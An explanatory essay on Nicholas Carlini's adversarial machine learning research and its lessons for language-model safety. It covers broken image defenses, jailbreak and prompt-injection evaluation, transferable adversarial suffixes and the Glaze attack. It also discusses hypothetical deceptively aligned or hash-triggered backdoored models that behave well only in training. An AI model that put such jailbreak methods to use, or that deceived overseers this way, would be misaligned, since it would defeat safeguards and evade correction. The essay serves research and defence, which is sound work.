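# Nicholas Carlini's lessons from adversarial machine learning for LLM safety research

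## Adversarial examples and a decade of failed defenses, 2013 to May 2024

Nicholas Carlini is a computer security researcher who looks for ways to attack machine learning systems. He finished his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018, worked at Google Brain and Google DeepMind, and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. Much of his work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong while a person sees no relevant difference. He has spent about a decade breaking other researchers' defenses against them. In 2024 he began presenting that history to AI alignment researchers as a warning.

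### How an attack works

The usual illustration of an adversarial example starts with a photograph of a tabby cat. An image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, labels it correctly with 88% confidence. After someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, the same classifier labels it "guacamole" with 99% confidence. Carlini showed both pictures in his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* and conceded that nobody is going to be harmed by this mistake. The worry was that anyone could produce such errors at will. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, had drawn attention to this problem.

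Finding the right adjustment takes no special insight into cats. A classifier has parameters, the numbers that training sets, and a loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answers get worse. Training computes the gradient of the loss, meaning the direction in which the loss climbs fastest, with respect to the parameters, and then moves the parameters the opposite way to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the parameters alone. He computes the gradient with respect to the input and moves the pixels so that the loss goes up. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, he looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

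$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$, $L$ is the loss, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. A common choice for small color photographs is $\epsilon = 8/255$, so no value may move by more than about 3% of its range. In practice the attacker takes many small steps uphill and, after each one, pulls back any pixel that has strayed past the limit. This procedure goes by the name of projected gradient descent. Carlini found it remarkable as a security researcher, because nothing like it exists for ordinary compiled software, where people have to hunt for bugs one at a time. Anyone who can train a model already has the tools to attack it.

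The limit $\epsilon$ is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. Most of the defenses in this history were meant to withstand a "white-box" attacker, who knows the model's parameters and how the defense works. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still gets right when such an attacker may alter each one within the limits of the threat model. Researchers can only measure it with the attacks they have, so a measured figure is an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

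Evaluations can mislead because a defense may disrupt an attack's search without removing the adversarial examples, a flaw called gradient masking. Suppose a defense rounds off pixel values before they reach the classifier. The gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so it gives the attacker no direction to search in, and the measured accuracy is high. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which someone who knows how a particular defense works designs against that defense.

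Jailbreaks and prompt injections are related attacks on language models. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model with an input that gets it to do what its safeguards should prevent. Safeguards are measures meant to stop the model from giving harmful help, such as refusal training or filters on inputs and outputs. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, make it act against the wishes of its user, who is usually the victim.

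### From distillation to adaptive attacks

Defensive distillation, an early defense by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, trained a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first one. The attacks of the day mostly failed against the second network. In 2016 Carlini and his doctoral adviser, David Wagner, showed that those attacks failed only because the distilled network's outputs were so extreme that the gradient shrank to almost nothing. They aimed their own attack at the raw scores the network computes before it turns them into probabilities, where the gradient was still usable, and succeeded against both distilled and ordinary networks.

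In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which were argued to have white-box robustness but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that results from the defense's own design. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, using the threat model stated in each defense's paper.

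Some defenses passed the image through a cleaning step with no usable derivative. Since such a step returns nearly the same image it received, the attacker can run it as normal in the forward direction and, when computing the gradient, treat it as if it had returned the image unchanged. Athalye and colleagues named the general form of this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Other defenses added randomness, which made any single gradient misleading, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. When a defense ran a long optimization loop that made gradients vanish or explode, a change of variables got around it. Four of the seven defenses fell to 0% accuracy without the adversarial training that some of the designers had added. The defense that was only partially broken kept 55% accuracy.

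Adversarial training itself held up. It puts the attack inside the training loop, so that the designer solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right],$$

choosing parameters that keep the average loss low even after an attacker has done his worst to each image. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues had proposed the version that Athalye and colleagues tested. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny color photographs in ten categories. That is a long way from solved, but it was real, and the attacks did not contradict what its designers had reported.

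The 2018 study also listed signs of a bad evaluation. If an attack without access to the gradient outperforms one with access, something is wrong with the second attack. Something is also wrong if an attack with no limit on $\epsilon$ succeeds less than 100% of the time, because the attacker could replace the whole image. In 2019 Carlini and a larger group of coauthors expanded this advice into guidelines for evaluating defenses. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) gives a short version, which includes performing adaptive attacks, trying several kinds of attack and making sure that each has run until it stops improving.

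Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more defenses from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. This time the designers had tried to attack their own defenses adaptively, but their attempts were incomplete.

### Sabre

By 2024, reviewers had little excuse for missing the signs of a flawed evaluation. That year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top conferences in computer security, still accepted *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024), which presents a defense that filters an input and reconstructs it before classification. In an essay of May 6, 2024, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini went through the paper's evaluation in a way that would let a reader with no background spot the errors.

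One of them needs only arithmetic. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits in which every pixel has a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Researchers typically let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is small enough that a 7 still looks like a 7. Diallo and Patras reported more than 60% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5.

An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn every image of a digit into the same solid gray square by setting all its pixels to 0.5. If the ten digits are equally common, whatever label the model gives that square will be correct for only 10% of the images, the same accuracy as random guessing. No defense can therefore exceed 10% accuracy at that perturbation size, and a higher figure can only come from a mistake in the evaluation. Carlini had already published this argument in two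 papers.

The other oddity was that, in an experiment on speech data, Sabre's accuracy rose from 83% on untouched inputs to 94% on attacked ones. Diallo and Patras attributed the increase to their defense removing noise. Carlini replied that, if so, an attacker would have done more damage by leaving the inputs alone. An attacker always has that option, so a competent attack can never raise accuracy.

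The cause was a bug in Diallo and Patras's evaluation code, which used BPDA, the substitute gradient from the 2018 study, at a step where it did not belong. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini reported that he removed it by editing one line and that robust accuracy fell to 0%. Diallo and Patras answered that their first code release had been incomplete. The new release contained a component that their paper did not describe. They said that it was not fundamental to the method and that they had left it out of the paper because of the conference's page limit. Carlini objected that if the component was needed for security, it belonged in the paper, and if it was not needed, the defense was insecure without it.

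Carlini broke the new version too, again with one line of code. This time the code lacked BPDA at a rounding step that did need it. The second attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image but on only 21% of the MNIST digits, and Diallo and Patras responded that the fix needed further adjustment for CIFAR-10. He then emailed them six times in six weeks for the details and appealed to the conference's program chairs, without result, before publishing the essay. In late May they sent him a much larger revision, and he returned its accuracy to 0% by disabling one line.

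The essay ends there, after the original defense and two fixes. The last version of the attack paper, from July 2024, covers a third fix and a fourth break, which left 4% robust accuracy. Carlini probably demonstrated this same break in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, where he gave the figure as about 5%, so the 0% and the 5% seem to belong to different versions of the code. In that demonstration, the model had 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the designers' own attack raised it to 100% on a small sample. Carlini changed a single character to reverse the direction of the attack's steps, and the accuracy collapsed. Diallo and Patras appear to have published no reply beyond the explanations that Carlini printed in the attack paper.

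The conference that accepted Sabre had also accepted another flawed defense in 2023. The defense's designers reported that an attacker would succeed only about 30% of the time with a perturbation of 2.5, even though a perturbation of 1.0 is enough to turn any image into any other. Carlini guessed that reviewers do not realize how hard the problem is. Even a reviewer who knows no complexity theory, he wrote, would call in an expert before accepting a proof that P equals NP. He also offered to buy dinner for the next person to break such a defense from a top security conference before he did. Hundreds of people had the skill by then, and he could not see why so few bothered.

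In the essay, Carlini wrote that he had broken over 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. In the talk, he said that researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples. The second figure shows how much work went into the subject, and he has never said that thousands of defenses were broken.

### The best case for the field

Carlini has acknowledged the objection that anyone who looks for bad papers will find them in any discipline. A fairer test is how much the best defenses have improved. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein provided a reasonable way to measure this in 2020 when they released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that works without tuning for each defense. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defenses, and lowers a defense's score when somebody finds a stronger attack. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon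 = 8/255$ has changed as follows.

| Defense published | Best robust accuracy so far |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

The first three rows show a gain of almost 22 points in under three years. Extending that trend in 2020, as Carlini said he was tempted to do, would have given about 90% by 2024. The actual gain after October 2020 was a little under 8 points. Carlini called this a plateau, which is slightly too strong because the numbers kept rising slowly up to 2024.

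It fits better after 2024. The same model was still at the top in April 2026, and Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that all 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard dated from 2018 to 2024. The lack of newer models may be partly due to researchers moving on to language models rather than to the difficulty of the problem. The runner-up scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, enough for first place, but an attack with BPDA reduced that to 73.10%.

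Two papers from 2026 report higher figures, but neither figure is directly comparable with the leaderboard's. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, fitted the leading model with a new final stage and measured 76.4%, using a quarter of the test images and his own attack protocol. His design includes a discontinuous step that misleads ordinary gradient attacks, which he acknowledged and tried to correct for. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, reached 76.63% without adversarial training. If that holds up against attacks designed for the method, it would be the more interesting result, because it would remove the step that takes the most computation. But their model is randomized, so it has to be tested with a different version of AutoAttack.

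Robustness also lowers accuracy on unmodified images. Bunzel calculated that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on such images. The best conventional model reaches 99.5%. These results all concern one narrow threat model. A model trained to withstand small changes to every pixel has only limited protection against other kinds of changes.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who produced the top entry, investigated why progress had slowed. They trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90%, regardless of computing power. They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimated that humans would also reach only about 90%, because the attack had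 changed about one image in ten so much that its original label no longer fit.

This somewhat weakens Carlini's remark in the talk that any five-year-old can solve the problem. The right target is closer to 90% than to 100%, so the field is further along than the raw score suggests. But progress is still slow. The leading model took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train, on 300 million synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance by the same route would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

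## The 2024 talk to alignment researchers

Carlini gave the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* on July 21, 2024, at a Vienna workshop on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, held the workshop just before the International Conference on Machine Learning and posted the video of the talk in September. According to FAR.AI's write-up, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), 129 people took part. Carlini told them he probably knew less about alignment than almost anyone else in the room. He had come to describe where their field might be in ten years if it followed the path of his own.

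His argument went like this:

1. It is easy to make a language model look aligned. GPT-4 refuses when someone asks it how to end humanity, but a user who rephrases the question can often get an answer. Good behavior on ordinary inputs is therefore not enough. What matters is the worst case, meaning the input on which the model behaves worst.
2. Researchers on image classifiers had the same problem with two advantages, a clear goal and a cheap, automatic way to test a defense.
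3. They made little progress anyway, as Sabre and the CIFAR-10 plateau show.
4. Language model safety lacks both advantages. Nobody knows how to write a function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. An automated attack needs even more than that, namely a score that rises gradually as the model comes closer to answering. Researchers often use the probability that the reply begins with an agreeable phrase, which sometimes works. But text consists of discrete tokens (words and pieces of words), so an attacker cannot nudge it the way he nudges a pixel. If his search finds nothing, some other wording may still succeed.
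5. Researchers will therefore publish defenses that other people try to break by hand, and nobody will know which ones work. Carlini expected a repeat of his own field's history, "but worse."
6. Alignment researchers should choose problems that they can solve without also solving adversarial examples. If they choose one that contains the adversarial example problem, he warned, "you're going to lose."

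Carlini already had measurements showing that a failed search for an adversarial input proves little. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) built tests that were certain to have a solution. They chose text that the language model GPT-2 nearly always continues in the same way, such as "Barack," which it follows with "Obama." They then put huge numbers of token sequences in front of that text until one produced a rare continuation, so they knew that at least one solution existed. When they gave two existing attack programs the same task, the better one solved 11% of the tests and the other 3%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, the better program still solved only 31%.

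Both programs had also mostly failed against Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic output. Without the tests, this could have been mistaken for robustness. Attacks that altered the picture always succeeded against models that accept pictures as well as text, and the team conjectured that better attacks on text would work too. A follow-up study that Carlini worked on soon confirmed this, using an automated search to find strings of characters that made models comply with harmful requests. Ege Cakar, a student who wrote up Carlini's later guest lecture at Harvard, reports that strings computed on a small version of Vicuna also worked on larger closed models such as GPT-4. Carlini put the success rate of such transfers at 20% to 80%.

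### Whether an attacker reveals the worst case

Many alignment researchers worry less about attackers than about models that go wrong by themselves. Carlini responded that if an adversary trying to cause a failure cannot do it, randomness will not cause it either, because otherwise the adversary would have succeeded. He applied this argument to a model that happens to discover how to deceive its user.

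For an attacker who searches every possible input, the claim is simply true. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model misbehaves on input $x$. However the inputs arise, the overall chance of misbehavior is an average of these probabilities, and an average cannot exceed the largest value:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)] \;\le\; \max_{x} p(x).$$

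Here $D$ is the distribution of inputs the model receives in use. If the attacker has shown that the maximum is zero, accidents are also impossible for any $D$.

No real attacker can do this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guidelines by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, states the claim more carefully. It treats the failure of a "powerful adversary" as only "strong evidence" that the system will not misbehave by chance. If a system fails once in a billion times, for example, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but someone who searches for it may well find it. This is a good reason to prefer attacks to random testing, but it does not establish how much evidence a failed attack provides.

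In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues defined a model's obscurity to a given attacker as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that attacker causes. This gap can be very large. One image defense had kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation, and they reduced it to 0% with a different attack. Even a thorough search covers only the inputs that the threat model allows. Kang, Sun and colleagues found in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) that image defenses give little protection beyond those inputs.

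An unsuccessful attack still provides some evidence about a model's failure rate. An attacker can always try ordinary inputs at random, and if 10,000 of them produce no failure, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. But Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that deployed models answer billions of queries a day. At 3 in 10,000, a billion queries would produce 300,000 failures. The practical weakness in Carlini's argument is that deployed models receive far more inputs than the attacker tried. A skilled attacker does better than random guessing, but nobody can say by how much.

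Jones and colleagues tried to fill this gap by extrapolation. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused it, and fitted a curve to the ten most dangerous queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, so it does not cover an attacker who invents a new kind of attack.

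Some failures are too rare for either approach. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied tiny models so that they could measure the true probabilities by drawing more than four billion samples. They picked outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. The methods that searched for triggering inputs did best, which supports Carlini's preference for adversarial testing. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, stress that for the rarest outputs, such a search often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero, although the true probability is positive.

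Wu and Hilton also give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that yields a chosen output. Random inputs would almost never yield it either, so the example doesn't undermine Carlini's claim as it stands. But if someone trained a model to misbehave only when the hash of its input had one particular value, no feasible search would reveal the misbehavior, and anyone who had the right input could cause it at will.

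The claim is weakest for failures that come from training, including his own example of deception. The inequality above holds for a model with fixed parameters. Further training changes the parameters, so a search of the current model does not cover later versions. An attacker also has to recognize a failure, which is difficult if the failure is a successful deception. Wu and Hilton discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only there. An exhaustive search would still find the inputs on which such a model misbehaves, but a real attacker would have to imitate deployment well enough to fool it.

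### The attacker inside the training process

FAR.AI had published a related warning 16 months before the talk. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) is about alignment schemes in which a helper model trains or checks the main model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model trains to get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model wrongly gives an answer a high score, that answer is an adversarial example, and training pushes the main model toward it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the adversary might be, in the essay's words, "a relatively stupid optimization process."

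FAR.AI subjectively rated the risk as high for learned reward models and for schemes in which AI systems help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone. It gave low to medium ratings to imitation learning, where training does little to reward the main model for fooling anyone, and to tools that only audit a model. The essay's best evidence came from Go, where FAR.AI's researchers had trained an adversary to play against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, though it was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. So greater ability does not automatically bring robustness, at least in Go.

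FAR.AI accepted that people can help by correcting the reward model during training, but doubted that they would always do so fast enough or notice every trick. It gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrived, a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever would. It counted the problem as solved as long as nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

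FAR.AI therefore favored alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable components, which is close to what Carlini advised in Vienna. He said there were many such ways of choosing a problem but did not name any. Cakar's notes on the Harvard lecture give an example for prompt injection, in which one model reads untrusted documents but has no permission to act, while another has permission to act but never sees the documents. Hidden instructions may still fool the first model, but it cannot carry them out, so the design limits the damage without making either model robust.

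### Is text easier to defend than images?

After the talk, Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, asked Carlini how optimistic he was that discrete text would be easier to defend than continuous images, as some people think. Carlini agreed that discrete text might make things a lot easier. An image classifier may take in a million continuous values, whereas a prompt has perhaps a thousand words, each from a list of about 100,000 tokens. But he worried that even if the problem was easier, evaluating defenses was much harder. He could tell within two days whether a defense for image classifiers worked, and he thought nobody could do the same for a language model.

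Attacking a model through text is harder than through images because the attacker has no smooth gradient to follow, and probably not because there are more possible inputs. A thousand tokens from a list of 100,000 allow $10^{5{,}000}$ different prompts, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values and can be altered in only about $10^{3{,}780}$ ways within the usual limit of 8/255. Nobody could try them all in either case. The lack of a gradient handicaps an honest tester just as much as an attacker, so a defender might have a good safeguard and be unable to show it.

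A second objection to Carlini's analogy is that people attacking a chatbot have less access than the image threat model assumes. That model gives the attacker the classifier's parameters, and Carlini conceded in the talk that this may have made the problem too hard. A company that offers a chatbot online keeps the parameters private, so an attacker can only send prompts and read the replies. In his slides for an earlier talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), Carlini listed robustness against worst-case attacks and robustness against practical attacks as separate goals. The dismal record of image defenses mostly concerns the worst case. Uesato and colleagues considered much of the reported progress against fully informed attackers illusory, but they thought there had been real progress against attackers without access to the model.

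Carlini has since moved toward this view. According to Cakar, he said at Harvard that the problem was really hard for language models too, but that he did not think it was as hard, partly because attackers lack direct access to the gradients and partly because the older setup had favored the adversary.

The objection is good but has limits. Keeping the parameters secret did not stop strings computed on Vicuna from working on closed models, and it does not help a developer who publishes the parameters. An attacker on a chatbot can also type anything, whereas an attacker on images had to stay close to an original input. The image record is thus a poor guide to how often deployed safeguards will fail, but it is better evidence that researchers misjudge their own defenses, which was Carlini's main concern.

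### The 2025 position paper

Carlini and three colleagues at ETH Zurich developed the argument further in February 2025. Their paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025), argues that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. It discusses six research areas, including jailbreaks, which show all three difficulties.

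A jailbreak's success is hard to define because it depends on whether the reply is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched the reply for certain phrases. Later ones mostly ask another language model to judge it, so the definition depends on that model. Prompts also have no natural limit comparable to the one on pixel changes. Bomb-making instructions are harmful whatever prompt produced them, so any prompt is allowed, including a trivial one such as a request to repeat a harmful text that the user has just typed in.

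Solving the problem is harder because attackers need a good search to find jailbreaks, and defenders need one to find examples for adversarial training. Rando and colleagues describe automated search over text as extremely inefficient and close to random, and report that human experts were still finding the strongest attacks. Defenders could train on attacks they already knew or add filters, but they had nothing like the mathematical guarantees that exist for some image defenses.

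Any flaw in the judge then becomes a flaw in the evaluation. Many judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless. A prompt that fools the model may also fool the judge, which then records a successful attack as a failure. A designer who filters replies with the same judge that grades the defense will get a perfect score whether or not the defense works. A model that refuses everything will also get a perfect score, so the tester must measure usefulness too, and people use language models for too many things to capture that in one test. Companies also update their closed models without notice, so a second team may not be testing the same system as the first.

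Rando and colleagues answer several objections. One is that jailbreaks are conceptually simpler than attacks on image classifiers, because a classifier must label guacamole as guacamole but never label a cat that way, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb in any context. They reply that a user can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions, so even "never" is hard to define and to check. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They answer that average behavior may have improved, but worst-case security had barely improved when they wrote.

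Rando and colleagues give somewhat different advice from Carlini's in Vienna. They want every paper to state whether it is about real-world security or scientific understanding. For security, they think an attack is worth demonstrating even if nobody can measure the harm exactly, provided that the harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend small, formally defined problems and give the pixel limit as their model, though Carlini's field had already spent a decade on that problem. The two pieces of advice are compatible if Carlini's is meant for people building safe systems, who should try not to need adversarial robustness, and theirs is meant for people studying robustness, who should pick a version of the problem where they can tell whether they are making progress. Rando and colleagues admit that even the small problems may stay unsolved, but they argue that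 researchers who cannot make progress on those have little hope with the vaguer ones.

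## The case for attack research and the move to Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

Carlini's attacks angered some people, who said that he did not care about humanity and only wanted to make the designers of defenses look bad. He replied in June 2024 with an essay, "Why I Attack," and went over its argument in a January 2025 interview with the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. According to the transcript in Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025), he thought the accusation was half true.

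Carlini had not chosen security in order to do the most good. Someone with that aim, he said, might become a doctor or study cancer. He did not find such work fun and could not motivate himself to do it. He had always enjoyed attacking things and thought he was much better at it than at anything else. His rule was to choose the work with the largest product of how good you are at it and how much it matters. By this rule, a person who is ten times better at breaking defenses than at biology should break defenses, unless the biology matters more than ten times as much. The product also has to be positive. Carlini had little respect for people whose work makes the world worse, because they could avoid that harm by doing nothing.

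The rule does not establish that attacks do any good, which is what his critics doubted. Carlini argues that they do mainly because it is valuable to know the truth. When the interviewer asked whether hacking machine learning systems might become illegal, he left the question to lawyers and policymakers, but he wanted them to base their decision on what is true rather than what they would like to be true. The same month, he told another podcast, in Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), that people should know about a weakness before they decide to take the risk, even if nobody can fix it.

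Carlini also said that attacking is often easier than defending. If a program is perfect except for one line where the programmer forgot to check a limit, an attacker will steer it to that line. The defender has to get every line right and, in machine learning, also withstand kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet. One attacker can therefore check the work of many designers, but this also makes attack papers easy to mass-produce. ICLR Blogposts' *do not write jailbreak papers* argues that most jailbreak papers look the same and are no longer valuable, and urges researchers to look for new vulnerabilities. Carlini's rule leads to the same conclusion, since the hundredth demonstration of a known weakness matters less than the first.

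### Disclosure when there is no patch

Publishing an attack can also help people who want to use it. Software security researchers argued about this for years. Some published every bug immediately, so that other programmers could learn from it and the vendor would feel pressure to fix it, while others told only the vendor. As Carlini explained in the Metacast transcript, they settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder warns the vendor, waits a reasonable period, then publishes. Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the bug. The finder has to stick to the deadline, because a company has little reason to fix a flaw that nobody else knows about.

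One of Carlini's own attacks fits this model. He and his colleagues found a way to recover a small part of an OpenAI model by querying it. They told OpenAI, which could block the attack by changing its interface, and published afterwards. Adversarial examples do not fit, because the owner of a classifier cannot fix the underlying problem. Researchers had already spent ten years on it, Carlini said, and "another 90 days is not going to help you at all." Biologists had made a similar point to him about new pathogens, where a waiting period protects nobody.

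Carlini did not know which comparison suits machine learning, though he leaned slightly toward software, and he expected the field to settle its norms within a year or two. He could not recall withholding any attack because of the harm it might cause, and he attributed this to choosing problems that seemed likely to do good. With this approach, the attacker judges the potential harm before he knows what he will find.

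### The attack on Glaze

In the same month as "Why I Attack," Carlini and three researchers at ETH Zurich published an attack on tools that artists were using to protect their livelihoods. The best known, Glaze, comes from a University of Chicago lab led by Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), it grew out of a 2022 online meeting where artists described what image generators were doing to them. Greg Rutkowski, whose work appears in fantasy games, had searched for his name and found AI imitations. The lab released Glaze for free in March 2023, and two years later people had downloaded it more than 5 million times.

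A forger can copy an artist's style by fine-tuning an image generator, which means training it further, on a few of the artist's pictures. The generator first compresses each picture into a shorter numerical description. Before the artist posts a picture, Glaze changes its pixels slightly so that this description resembles that of a picture in a different style. A Monet altered this way still looks like a Monet to a person, but the generator may learn cubism from it. The artist is using adversarial examples as a defense.

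An artist using this approach has to move first, as the designer of a defended classifier does. Once a picture is online, the forger can pick any training method, including one that did not exist when the artist posted it. The protection may therefore fail, even though adversarial examples have proved so hard to get rid of. Carlini co-wrote a 2021 paper that made this argument about similar tools for hiding faces from facial recognition. Glaze's developers cite that work on their website and concede the point, calling Glaze "not a permanent solution" and a first step while artists wait for help from the law.

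Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, protected 18 pictures by each and fine-tuned a generator on them. They did this once without trying to get around the protection and once with each of four methods for defeating it, which they built mostly from existing software. Nobody has a formula for artistic style, so they paid people online to judge the results. Each judge compared an image from a generator trained on protected art with one from a generator trained on the unprotected originals. One group of comparisons asked which image looked better, and another asked which was closer to the artist's style. With ten prompts per artist and five judges per comparison, the forger's success rate was

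$$\frac{1}{10\cdot 5}\sum_{\text{prompts}}\;\sum_{\text{judges}} \mathbf{1}[\text{judge prefers the image from protected art}],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A rate near 0% would mean that protection spoils every forgery. At 50%, judges have no preference, so the protection achieves nothing.

The best single method had a median success rate above 40% against each of the three tools. It worked about equally well for the historical artists (42.2%) and the contemporary ones (43.5%), whose work probably appeared little in the generator's training data. The result for contemporary artists mattered because the Glaze team had dismissed an earlier attack as ineffective against artists whose work was not well represented there.

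Glaze also protected art less well than its designers had reported when the forger made no effort to defeat it. In the designers' tests, 6% of copies made from protected art had succeeded and 4% of copies made from unprotected art had failed. A judge would prefer a copy made from protected art only if that copy succeeded or the copy made from unprotected art failed, which should have happened at most 10% of the time. Hönig and colleagues found that judges preferred it 30% of the time. They thought the likely reason was their fine-tuning script, a standard one that differed slightly from the Glaze team's.

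These results show that the tools are unreliable, though the paper's phrase "easily bypassed" is a bit strong for some artists. Judges still slightly preferred the copies made from unprotected art, choosing those made from protected art 42% or 43% of the time. Protection also varied a lot between artists, who had no way to check whether they were among the better protected. A forger who tried all four methods and kept the best image did beat the comparison image, but the comparison image came from a single attempt. The judges were also not artists, as most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the tools' limits. Hönig and colleagues answer that ordinary people may be the customers, so a forgery that satisfies them can hurt an artist's business.

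### Is imperfect protection better than none?

Hönig and colleagues warned the makers of the tools before publishing. The Glaze team thanked them for the warning and the rigorous tests. It confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0, which had come out after the user study ended. The team released version 2.1 with changes aimed at the attack.

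The team was less impressed by the forgeries, saying that the attack removes details of the artist's style along with the protection, which particularly damages faces, textured art and high-contrast pictures. Smooth, flat styles such as anime were more vulnerable to the attack. The team first tested its own version of the attack. After the researchers shared their code, the team acknowledged that the researchers' version produced better images.

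The larger disagreement was about whether artists should have such tools at all. The Glaze team took the paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none. It replied that people find virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters very useful even though they are imperfect too. It argued that AI is harming artists every day, so a tool can help a great deal even if someone breaks it later. According to the team, most artists understand that the struggle will continue, and they will update the tool and treat their pictures again as new attacks appear.

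One objection to publishing a way to defeat the protection is that it exposes artists further and gives them nothing in return. Artists who have already posted their pictures cannot take back the copies that others have downloaded, and they have no stronger tool to switch to. Hönig and colleagues respond that even low-skilled forgers could have defeated the tools from the start, because the necessary software already existed. This is only partly convincing. By their own account, earlier researchers had tried much the same methods and found them ineffective, and a forger who read the paper learned which small changes made them work.

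Artists who are still deciding whether to post have the opposite interest, because they need to know the tool's limits in advance. Carlini said on Security Cryptography Whatever that the tool cannot hurt people who would post their pictures anyway. But others who would have kept their work offline may post it because someone has told them that the tool will keep it safe. If training methods change a year and a half later and the protection stops working, they are worse off than if the tool had never existed. Carlini said people should use such tools while knowing what they were getting, which is milder than the position the Glaze team had attributed to the paper.

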